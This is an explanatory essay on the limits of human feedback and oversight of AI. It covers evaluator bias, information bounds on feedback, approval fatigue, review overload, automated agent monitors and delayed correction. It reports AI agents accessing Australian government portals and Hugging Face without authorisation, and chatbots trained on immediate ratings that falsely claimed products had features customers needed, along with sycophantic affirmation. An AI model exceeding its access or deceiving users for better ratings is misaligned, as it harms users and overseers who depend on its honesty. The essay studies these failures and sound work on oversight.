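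People who got the affirming version felt more in the right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points on a seven-point scale in the two imagined settings and by 1.04 points in the live conversations. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the affirming one.

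Yet participants rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the affirming AI more and said they were more likely to use it again. In one of the experiments, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and told others that an AI had written the same text. Participants thought less of the reply when they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgement of the conflict just as much.

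The study compared an AI that approved with one that disapproved and had no neutral version, so it can't show how much of the gap came from affirmation making people more certain and how much came from criticism making them less certain. The live conversations were also about conflicts in which either side might reasonably have claimed to be right. Those participants' opinions followed the AI's, but there is no way to tell how many of them ended up mistaken. The imagined conflicts are stronger evidence of error, because the Reddit community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in each of them.

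### A sensor that drifts

Engineers call it drift when a sensor's offset changes over time. In the equation from the first section, b becomes b at time t:

y(t) = h(x(t)) + b(t) + v(t)

A human evaluator's drift can depend on what they are measuring, unlike the drift of a thermometer whose parts age regardless of the room's temperature. Someone who spends an hour with an AI that takes their side may come away more certain of their own view and more trusting of the AI. If they then rate its next answer, they do so with that added certainty and trust.

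Cheng and colleagues questioned each participant once, right after the reply or conversation. They did not test whether the effect lasts or changes a second rating, so drift in later ratings is an inference from their results. The inference is plausible because the experiments changed participants' trust in the AI and their belief that they were right, and either change could affect how they respond the next time the AI agrees with them.

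*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* treats sycophancy as a sampling problem. Suppose a user is 60% sure of something and believes that the assistant is right 80% of the time. If the assistant agrees, Bayes' rule raises the odds in favour from 1.5:1 to 6:1, so the user becomes 86% sure. If a second assistant with the same supposed accuracy also agrees, the user becomes 96% sure. But if both assistants would have agreed whatever the truth was, their answers carried no information, and the user should still be 60% sure. The user calculated correctly but was wrong about how reliable the assistants were, and cannot detect this mistake from the agreement itself.

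A product's pool of evaluators can drift even if no individual changes. People who enjoy being affirmed may return more often while people who find it irritating leave, so the feedback increasingly comes from those who like affirmation. Paid raters who judge strangers' conversations have less at stake and probably drift less in this way, though they may get used to the style of the responses after reading thousands of them. All of this can happen before a model is trained on the ratings, and that training can enlarge the bias.

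### What calibration requires

An engineer calibrates an instrument by comparing its readings with a reference. If a thermometer shows 2°C in melting ice, which is at 0°C, the engineer can subtract 2°C from later readings near that temperature.

The same method works for an evaluator's bias. Suppose experts carefully check 400 pairs of responses and find the two in each pair equally good, although one is longer. If raters choose the longer response 62% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives length an undeserved advantage of log(0.62/0.38), or 0.49 points. If raters then choose the longer response in a new pair 70% of the time, its lead is 0.85 points. Subtracting 0.49 leaves 0.36, so raters without this bias would choose it about 59% of the time.

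Chance makes the 62% uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way, which puts the advantage between 0.3 and 0.7 points. The correction also assumes that the new pair resembles the ones the experts checked. A length bonus measured on recipes may not apply to legal advice, and if the raters' judgments drift, the developer has to measure the bonus again.

In Sharma and colleagues' study of misconceptions, evaluators became less reliable as the questions got harder. Experts can usually supply reference answers with the least effort for easy questions, but a correction based on those would be too small for the hard ones.

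### Why behaviour alone cannot supply the reference

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that no amount of observed behaviour is enough on its own to determine which of a person's choices are mistakes. Observing evaluators more closely therefore can't replace a reference.

They divide a person into two parts. The reward function R describes what the person wants. The planner p turns wants into actions, and contains all of the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. The observed behaviour, or policy π, is the result of applying one to the other:

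p(R) = π

An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R. Suppose that, in every pair of answers, an evaluator picks the more confident one. At least four explanations fit:

| What the evaluator wants | How the evaluator chooses |
|---|---|
| Accurate answers | Takes confidence as a sign of accuracy |
| Confident answers | Picks what they want |
| Hedged answers | Always picks the opposite of what they want |
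| Nothing in particular | Picks the confident answer out of habit |

All four predict the same choices, so another thousand comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish them. But they call for different AI systems. The first evaluator needs accurate answers, even hedged ones, which would annoy the second. The general result has a short proof. For any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and simply produces the observed behaviour, as in the last row, so any reward function is compatible with any behaviour.

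Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that we can't rule out the explanations that seem silly here by preferring the simplest one that fits, as scientists often do. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can describe it. The last three rows need only short programs, because each explanation can be built from the behaviour itself with a few extra instructions. The program for the first row has to specify how much confidence misleads this person and on which subjects. A preference for simplicity would therefore tend to reject the explanation most people would find reasonable.

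This last step is an argument rather than a proof, and Armstrong and Mindermann label it a conjecture. Program length also depends on the programming language. But even if the true explanation is short and the language is ordinary, simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. If we start with the correct account of a person, reverse everything they want, and reverse the planner so that it pursues the opposite of what it is given, the two reversals cancel out. The behaviour is unchanged, and the program is barely longer.

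The Bradley-Terry model used in RLHF assumes that evaluators choose according to their true scores, apart from random errors. Under that assumption, a consistent preference for confident answers can only mean that people value confidence, so the model treats every shared bias as a value.

### Assumptions that fill the gap

Armstrong and Mindermann expect that a few normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people want and how they reason, would make the problem solvable with enough data. People already rely on such assumptions when they judge one another's mistakes, and they often agree. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. Behaviour alone doesn't prove that this is an error, since somebody could in theory want to pay according to their social security number, but almost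 everyone would accept the assumption that nobody does. It is just as safe to assume that the order of two responses on a screen should not affect which is better, and a developer can test for that bias by swapping the responses.

A second approach is to set tasks where the observer already knows what the person is trying to do. If an evaluator has to pick the accurate answer and there is an answer key, wrong choices reveal the planner. The observer can then apply that knowledge to tasks without a key. Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in early work that learned planners from such examples, and in another method that starts by assuming near-rational behaviour and then adjusts to fit a person's systematic errors.

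Hosking and colleagues' experiment shows why it helps to have a known answer. The correlation between assertiveness and quality ratings fits both of the first two rows of the table, because people may simply like an assertive style. The factual error counts are more informative because the researchers could compare the false statements that crowdworkers found with their own labels. Crowdworkers missed more errors when the tone was assertive, which is strong evidence that the tone misled them, whether or not they also liked it.

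The second approach still assumes that people reason in the same way on tasks with and without an answer key, but someone who knows there is a key may take more care. The conflicts that Cheng and colleagues studied have no answer key, so they used the Reddit community's verdicts as the reference. They report that the results held up when they used crowdworkers' judgements instead. Both references are human opinions, though, so a correction based on either would bring an evaluator into line with that group's norms.

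## How much information can human evaluators supply?

Even unbiased evaluators can give a developer only a limited amount of information in a working day. Information theory measures this amount in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question supplies one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand. Ten bits are enough to pick out one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities.

### Bits per comparison

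An infallible judgement of which of two responses is better supplies one bit. A fallible judgement supplies less, because the developer has to allow for the chance that it is wrong. If an evaluator is right with probability p, and either response was equally likely to be the better one, each comparison supplies

1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(p) is the entropy, which here means the uncertainty that remains after the developer has seen the judgement.

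| Evaluator is right | Bits per comparison | Comparisons per bit, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.007 | 138 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 34 |
| 75.5% | 0.20 | 5.1 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1 |

The 75.5% row is the accuracy implied by Anthropic's 63% agreement rate if all comparisons are equally hard. An evaluator who is right 90% of the time supplies nearly three times as much information as one who is right 75.5% of the time. Close calls supply almost none, because people do little better than chance on them.

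At 0.2 bits each, 100,000 comparisons supply at most about 20,000 bits, which is 2.5 kilobytes or roughly 400 words of plain text. The true figure is lower because many judgements are predictable. If a reward model already assigns a 90% probability to one response being better, the choice of an evaluator who is right 75.5% of the time adds only about 0.07 bits. Even this small total can noticeably change a chatbot's behaviour, because the starting model has already learned from its training text what polite, evasive or careful answers look like, and the comparisons only have to select among things it can already do.

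### Scores, rankings and corrections

Richer feedback can supply more information. A score on a five-point scale can supply up to 2.3 bits, and a ranking of four responses up to 4.6 bits. At roughly one bit per letter, a common estimate for English prose, a 50-word correction contains about 250 bits.

Much of this is not information about what the developer wants to know. Suppose an evaluator gives the right score 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four wrong scores at random. Each score then supplies 0.55 bits, which is less than a quarter of the ceiling but still more than a typical comparison supplies. Scores are also less informative when evaluators use the scale differently, so that one person gives a 4 where another gives a 3. This difference cancels out when the same person compares two responses. Many of the bits in a written correction reflect the evaluator's choice of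 words, but a correction can also identify the fault, which a thousand clicks may not do. For example, "The dose is for adults, and the patient is six" shows which part of the answer was wrong.

A ten-minute correction is a better use of an evaluator's time than one-minute comparisons only if it supplies more than ten times as much useful information as a single comparison.

### From values to judgements to labels

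A better form of feedback helps only if the evaluator has more to tell. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, models feedback as a channel with two stages. U is the target, meaning what people truly want in a given context. The evaluator forms a judgement H about it, then expresses the judgement as a label Y:

U → H → Y

An evaluator might want a medical answer to be accurate, calm and careful about doses. After two minutes of reading, they have a general impression that answer A is better, and they click on A. Some information about what they wanted is lost when they form that impression, and more is lost when they reduce it to a click.

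Cao defines cognitive capacity as the most information the judgement can hold about the target, and articulation capacity as the most the label can hold about the judgement. The label depends on the target only through the judgement, so it can't contain more information about the target than the smaller of these capacities. If the judgement holds 6 bits and the label can express 1, the label contains at most 1 bit about the target. Replacing the 1-bit label with a written report that can express 20 bits raises the limit to 6 bits, but making the report more expressive can't raise it further.

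Cao expects the cognitive stage to be the usual bottleneck. For a single comparison this is doubtful, given the one-bit limit on the click.

The next step is to work out how well any learner could do with this much information. Cao supposes that there are M possible targets, all equally likely, and that each calls for a different action. On a scale from 0 to 1, the right action costs at most ε and any wrong one costs at least ε + Δ. Fano's inequality, a standard result about guessing from limited information, then gives a floor for the risk, which is the learner's average loss:

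risk ≥ (ε + Δ) × (1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M)

C is the capacity, in bits, of the narrower stage. (Cao uses natural logarithms, so the 1 appears as log 2 in that paper.) If the right-hand side is negative, the floor is zero.

If people can differ on ten yes-or-no questions about how an assistant should behave, there are 1,024 possible targets. Suppose the capacity is 4 bits, ε = 0 and Δ = 1, so the right action incurs no loss and any wrong one incurs the maximum loss. The floor is then 1 − 5/10, so the learner chooses a wrong action at least half the time.

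The learner may do worse than the floor. If the label always answers four of the ten questions and the learner guesses the other six, it gets everything right only once in 64 attempts. If the label identifies the target completely 40% of the time and is blank otherwise, it also supplies 4 bits on average, but the learner fails about 60% of the time. The floor applies in both cases. Reducing the risk of error to 0.1 would require a channel capacity of at least 8 bits.

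Along with the floor, Cao gives a ceiling on the risk, based on a standard bound on how much worse a model can do on new cases than on its training data. In this example, if the ceiling's complexity term is as large as the capacity allows, the ceiling is at least 1.18, which adds no information because the risk can't exceed 1.

### Can more labels help?

The formula for the floor doesn't include the number of labels, and Cao concludes that more samples alone cannot lower the risk. This follows from Cao's setup, in which the learner sees one label for each target and the analysis of training data draws a new target for every sample. Ten thousand labels then describe ten thousand different targets, and a learner facing the next target still has only one label for it.

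Many labels about the same target do accumulate information. If n labels are independent given the target, they can together supply up to n × C bits, and the floor becomes

(ε + Δ) × (1 − (nC + 1) / log₂ M)

In the example, the floor falls from 0.5 with one label to 0.1 with two and zero with three. At zero, the argument no longer rules out success, though success isn't guaranteed. Three labels can cover all ten questions if the evaluator answers a different four each time.

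However, if the evaluator answers the same four questions every time, a thousand labels supply no more information than one. The same is true if the labels all express a single judgement in different ways, because the evaluator's cognitive capacity then limits the total information they supply. Cao's conclusion therefore does hold for blind spots that evaluators share, just as averaging does not remove shared errors.

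Real training includes both cases. A developer's policy on how cautious medical answers should be stays the same across thousands of prompts, so more comparisons can keep improving the reward model's estimate of it. Whether a patch contains a bug is a new question for each patch, and often one person looks at it once. Even there, Cao's floor may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that the context reveals nothing about the target, and code usually reveals a good deal. Cao's work is theoretical and leaves measuring these capacities to future research, so nobody knows whether 4 bits is realistic.

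Cao also divides what a model learns from its labels into information about the targets, which cannot exceed the capacity, and a remainder that reflects evaluators' noise and habits. Once a model has extracted the useful information, it can fit the labels more closely only by learning the remainder. Cao suggests that this may help explain sycophancy, but doesn't test the idea.

Evaluators also have to take in information before judging it. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (Nixon, 2026) studies two agents with different amounts of memory. In one illustration, the larger agent can distinguish five situations, while the smaller one can only sort them into two groups. If the groups are equally common, and so are the situations within each group, the larger agent must send at least log₂ 5 − log₂ 2, or about 1.3 bits per step. Otherwise the smaller agent will confuse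 situations in which the larger one means to act differently. An AI model reporting to a human overseer would be the larger agent, and a report that was too short would merge cases the overseer needs to distinguish. However, Nixon's experiments used small simulated environments and don't give a figure for people.

### Keeping up with an error that grows

The target in Cao's model is fixed while the learner guesses, but in a control loop the plant may move away from the setpoint during that time.

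Suppose an error grows by a factor a at every step unless the controller corrects it, with a greater than 1. The controller knows the error only to within some interval, and after one step that interval is a times as wide. A message of R bits can tell the controller which of 2^R equal parts of the interval contains the error. The width therefore changes by a factor of a/2^R at each step, and it shrinks only if

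R > log₂ a

This is the data-rate theorem, which Nair and Evans, and Tatikonda and Mitter, proved in more general forms in the early 2000s. Controlling an error that doubles at each step requires more than 1 bit per step, and controlling one that grows by 10% requires more than 0.14 bits. If several independent errors are growing, the required rates add up, and a better controller can't compensate for a rate that is too low.

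If each comparison is 75.5% accurate, controlling an error that doubles at each step would take at least six comparisons per step. Even six may not be enough, because the error can grow large during a run of wrong judgements before correct ones reduce it.

To apply the theorem to an AI system, we would need a measurable departure from intended behaviour that grows by a roughly constant factor, *a*, when nobody corrects it. An agent that builds each step of a long task on the last might have one, as might a series of models in which each helps to train the next, but nobody seems to have measured *a* for either. A chatbot with fixed weights doesn't obviously have one, because its mistakes in one week, however frequent, don't make the next week's mistakes larger.

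The corrections would also have to reach the error in time, and the information about it would have to come from the evaluators. Automated tests also supply bits, which would reduce the number people have to provide. We also can't infer *a* from the growth in an AI system's output. A company that produces three times as much code doesn't need three times as many bits of correction if the extra code goes wrong in the same few ways. The theorem counts only information about the quantities that are growing, so reviewers could supply many bits about formatting and still lose control of something else.

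### Attention

An evaluator's accuracy is fixed in these calculations, but in practice it falls when the evaluator is tired or bored. In the 1940s, researchers found that radar operators missed more signals the longer they watched. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement and have studied it ever since.

Approving an AI agent's actions is a similar job. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

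Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to run commands. That rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were acceptable. But at that rate, each answer supplies at most 0.19 bits on average, however carefully users choose. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work, so a verdict on a plan can supply up to 0.96 bits on average.

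Anthropic also tested attention directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Suppose that people reject 3% of safe commands, as users do overall, and 13.6% of dangerous ones. If half of all commands were dangerous, each click would supply about 0.03 bits about whether a command was safe, as much as a comparison by someone who is right 60% of the time. If people rejected only 5% of dangerous commands, each click would supply 0.002 bits. In practice, far fewer than half of commands are dangerous, so the real figures would be lower.

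Anthropic's automated classifier, which judges commands in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 it missed, whereas they would have stopped about 16 if the two had failed independently. Adding their review to the classifier's would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to support a change to its own product, which now uses the classifier by default. The testers had no code of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than real users. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline over a session compares different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when the command appeared. Anthropic also found a difference in the same direction in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained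 serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. However, users had chosen their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm.

Many people stop answering permission requests. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either turned on a mode that skips the requests or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands, which can run almost any program on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off.

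### More output than reviewers

Careful people can also run out of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting them.

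By April 2026, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to 1.5 times. The load on each reviewer doubled, and review changed in kind:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. The amount of careful review per person therefore appeared fixed. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. The median size of a change also rose, from 35 to 61 lines.

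This did not visibly harm the code. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the lost reviews had found few faults, or the automated reviewers found the same ones. But these measures record only problems that somebody noticed, and fewer people were looking for them. He and colleagues call the measures coarse and note that a stable acceptance rate means little once review has become more lenient. The study covers one company with unlimited access to AI tools, and describes the trends in review without isolating their causes.

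The shift to AI reviewers may also change how people judge. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's suggestions without checking them, and a reviewer who sees that an AI has already passed a change has reason to look less closely. The rise in silent approvals is consistent with this, but we would also expect it from people who have twice as much to review.

AI-written code can also take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code took people 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. It also cites evidence that many AI-generated pull requests get no review.

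Some developers see human review as the obstacle. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a split between those who want to remove it and those who think people must stay accountable at every step. StrongDM, a software company, tells its agents that code "must not" be reviewed by humans. The economic pressure to remove review follows from Amdahl's law, which describes how much speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. If review takes 20% of the time needed to produce software, making everything else instantaneous speeds up production only fivefold. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

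AI agents can produce far more output than people could read. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Automated monitors analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. Human review at ten seconds per decision would have required more than 17,000 people working full time.

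Anthropic instead has automated systems check every action before it happens, and they block about one in 47,000. A second system examines the agents' activity afterwards. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for further automated review and passes about 50 of the most urgent cases to people. People can read 50 cases a week carefully, but that is about one case for every 4.5 million decisions, though a single case may contain many decisions. People will learn of a problem this way only if the automated systems rank it among the most urgent.

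## What happens when human feedback arrives late, or before the outcome is known?

At Anthropic, people read flagged transcripts after the agents have acted. By the time someone objects, the agent may have moved on to other work, or a newer model may have replaced it, so the feedback can lead a developer to correct a fault that is no longer there. Feedback can also come too early, as when a rater compares two pieces of advice that nobody has followed yet. The rater has to guess how each would turn out, and the feedback can reward advice that only sounds good.

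### Correcting the same fault twice

Suppose a chatbot refuses 10 more requests per thousand than its developer wants, and call this excess x. Before each release, the developer reads users' complaints and reduces refusals by k times the excess they reveal. If the complaints concern a version d releases older than the current one, then

x(t+1) = x(t) − k × x(t − d)

Here k is the gain. With k = 1, the developer tries to remove the whole reported excess at once. The table shows what happens if the fault first appears in release 0.

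| Release | Excess with no delay | Excess with a delay of one release | Excess with a delay of two releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| 6 | 0 | 10 | −20 |
| 7 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 9 | 0 | −10 | 30 |
| 10 | 0 | −10 | 40 |

With a delay of one release, the developer fixes the fault in release 2, then receives complaints about release 1, which still had the fault, and makes the same correction again. Release 3 therefore refuses 10 too few requests, and the cycle repeats every six releases. With a delay of two releases, the same policy produces swings that keep growing.

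The swings die out only if the gain is below 2 with no delay, below 1 with a delay of one and below 0.62 with a delay of two. In general, the limit for a delay of d is 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)), which is 0.15 at a delay of ten. Later feedback therefore requires smaller corrections. With a delay of two and a gain of 0.25, the excess drops below 1 by release 6 and later overshoots by no more than 1.4, but users live with most of the fault for several releases.

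A developer can do better by tracking corrections that the complaints don't yet reflect. In the one-release example, the developer would remember that release 2 had already removed the excess and would ignore the late complaints about release 1. This requires knowing how strongly each change affects the model's behaviour, which is often uncertain for a language model. Some learning algorithms provably converge despite delayed feedback, but real training may not meet the conditions the proofs assume.

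The classic treatment of a person with a reaction delay inside a control loop is the crossover model, which the American engineer Duane McRuer and his colleagues developed in the 1960s from experiments on piloting. Over the range of frequencies that decides whether the loop is stable, the pilot and the aircraft together behave roughly as if

rate of change of error at time t = −ω × error at time t − τ

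This is the release example in continuous time, with ω as the gain and τ as the delay. The loop is stable if ω × τ is below π/2, or about 1.57. For a pilot who reacts after 0.3 seconds, the gain can be up to 5.2 per second. If a developer learns about faults after 60 days and doesn't account for corrections already under way, the loop is stable only if they remove less than 2.6% of the reported error per day.

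McRuer's pilots adjusted their responses to suit the aircraft they were controlling. They could see the effect of each correction almost at once, whereas a developer who waits two months for the result gets much less practice.

### How long it took to notice

Developers learn about some faults quickly because users see them. In 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o within days. It can take much longer to notice what an agent does out of sight.

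On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The date comes from Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, via ABC News and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) confirms that its models accessed government sites without authorisation in June, during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI identified the activity in mid-August, about eight weeks later, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). It notified the Australian agency on 10 September, twelve weeks after the agent opened the files.

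Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the portal contains aggregate statistics and that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. But the government's own systems had also failed to detect the access, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying an investigation would look into why.

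OpenAI found the June activity because it was reviewing older work after another incident, in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Without that incident, the delay might have been longer. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and *Fortune*'s coverage date the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

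Two cases are too few to establish a typical delay, and both were eventually discovered. But they show why a count of known incidents can be too low. If one incident happens every week and each takes eight weeks to discover, about eight are undiscovered at any time. A single OpenAI review in August found activity at four Australian government organisations, although the material at one of them appears to have been public anyway.

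The release example also assumes that a later correction can cancel an earlier error. A developer can reverse a change in how often a chatbot refuses, but once an agent has read a file, nobody can undo that. Late feedback can only prevent the agent from repeating such an action. During training, the agent may repeat it before the feedback arrives, because an algorithm that rewards an agent for finding an answer will also reinforce an unauthorised way of finding it until somebody objects.

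### Judging advice before anyone follows it

The simplest way to avoid premature judgements is to wait for the outcome, but this delays the feedback. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this trade-off with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which shows evaluators a simulated outcome before they judge.

They argue that when a customer rates a shopping chatbot right after talking to it, the rating reflects an expected value, because the customer doesn't yet know whether the product will be any good. The expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the customer thinks each one is. The chatbot's answer can change what the customer expects without changing the product.

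Liang and colleagues call the true value of a purchase its utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks a feature the customer needs scores −1. A suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable option scores 1.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on offer has it. An honest chatbot says so, the customer buys nothing, and the utility is 0. Another chatbot falsely says that the cheapest one has 8K, and the customer is now 95% sure of getting the best possible purchase. The customer's expected utility is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9, so the false answer gets the better rating, even though the actual utility is −1. The customer wants only a suitable television, not flattery, and the rating is wrong because it was given before the outcome was known.

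Liang and colleagues simulated shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. In each conversation, a customer chose one of three options or none. The chatbot could see a table of the options' features, with some entries unspecified, but the customer had to ask about them. The chatbots were two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and chose which of two stores had given better service, producing 10,000 training comparisons for each setting.

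In standard training, the simulated customer compared the stores right after the conversations and purchase decisions. With partial hindsight, the customer learned whether the chosen product met the requirement before comparing the stores.

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while utility fell. For Llama-2-7B in the shopping setting, satisfaction ended at 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, and average utility ended at −0.71. Since no purchase scores below −1, at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed, which was worse than buying nothing. With partial hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and average utility was +0.18.

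### What people thought afterwards

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on partial hindsight. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, a measure of regret.

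| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings don't distinguish the two chatbots, since a gap of 0.05 points is well within chance for groups of this size. A company that asked customers to rate them at the end of the chat would have concluded that they were equally good. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, people's first ratings had no significant correlation with the utility they got, so the ratings were nearly useless as a guide to it. The correlation was significant for the other chatbot, even though the same kind of customer answered the same question.

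The effects also reached beyond shopping. HaluEval tests whether a model can spot fabricated content in answers to questions, dialogues and summaries. Training Llama-3-8B on immediate feedback in the shopping setting lowered its accuracy on the question-answering part from 57% to 50%. Hindsight training left it almost unchanged, at 58%.

All the training feedback came from a language model, so the results depend on how closely its judgments match people's. Liang and colleagues compared the two on ten scenarios, each judged by 30 people, and the model's preference matched the majority's in all ten. That is encouraging, but a model that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match it on all ten scenarios about one time in twenty. The chatbots were also small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the study is better evidence of how training on immediate ratings changes a model than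 of how often current assistants mislead customers.

### Can a simulated outcome replace a real one?

Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how far hindsight can be wrong if it covers only the first N steps after a conversation. If each later step counts γ times as much as the one before it, the error in comparing two chatbots is at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

Suppose rewards at each step range from 0 to 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the evaluator's estimate could be off by up to 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. If later consequences matter more, with γ = 0.99, the evaluator needs to see about 760 steps to reduce the possible error to 0.05. An evaluator can judge a restaurant recommendation by the end of the evening but could need years to judge career advice.

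Simulating the outcome avoids the wait, but the simulator can be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that its mistakes are less dangerous than a customer's, because it doesn't see the chatbot's sales talk and so can't be persuaded by it to make an overly optimistic forecast. When they used the chatbot's own small model as the simulator, average utility for Llama-2-7B was still +0.12.

This protects against persuasion but doesn't remove every incentive to exploit the simulator. If the simulator consistently underestimates one drug's side effects, a chatbot that recommends the drug will earn good ratings without misleading anyone about the drug. The shopping experiments provide little evidence about this risk, because a table of features determined whether a product was suitable. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes with many stages and complex causes would need a more elaborate simulation.

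Even accurate hindsight leaves out whatever the evaluator doesn't see. In one example from the study, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on partial hindsight recommended a $950 model as the only suitable one, although a $770 model also had adjustable racks. The customer bought the $950 model and learned, correctly, that it had them. The purchase scored 0.81 instead of 1 on the study's scale, but the hindsight feedback would not have revealed the loss.

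### Guessing what the agent will do next

Someone who rates an agent's behaviour often has to predict both what the world will do and what the agent will do later. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for an excellent driver but worse for a clumsy one, so a rater who sees a clip of the car driving safely along the cliff has to predict how well it will drive after training.

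In a small decision problem, a safe action earns 0 points, and a risky action leads to a second choice where the agent either wins 10 points or loses 10. If the agent makes the losing choice with probability q, the risky action is worth 10 − 20q on average. A rater who expects q to be 0.1 values the risky action at 8 points and prefers it. If q is really 0.7 after training, the risky action is worth −4, and the agent has learned to choose it over the better, safe action.

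Raters should therefore have in mind the best agent that training on their comparisons could actually produce, according to Dandekar and colleagues, rather than always reward what a perfect agent would do. For a simplified case with error-free preferences, they show that misjudging the value of an action by δ reduces the trained agent's total reward by at most δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, an error of one point could reduce total reward by up to ten points.

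In a simulated grid with a goal and two cliffs, one experiment varied how often the agent acted at random and how often the simulated rater assumed it did. The rater's correct assumption gave the best result in three of the four conditions. In the fourth, where the agent acted at random 10% of the time, the result was better when the rater assumed it never did. Underestimating the agent also lowered its average return, which fell from 7.92 to 3.47 when an agent that never acted at random learned from a rater who expected random actions half the time.

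Dandekar and colleagues tested whether people's preferences depend on such beliefs. They showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well and another a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw neither. Everyone then compared pairs of clips of legal driving, in which one car was faster and the other more cautious. The final analysis covered 46 people in each group.

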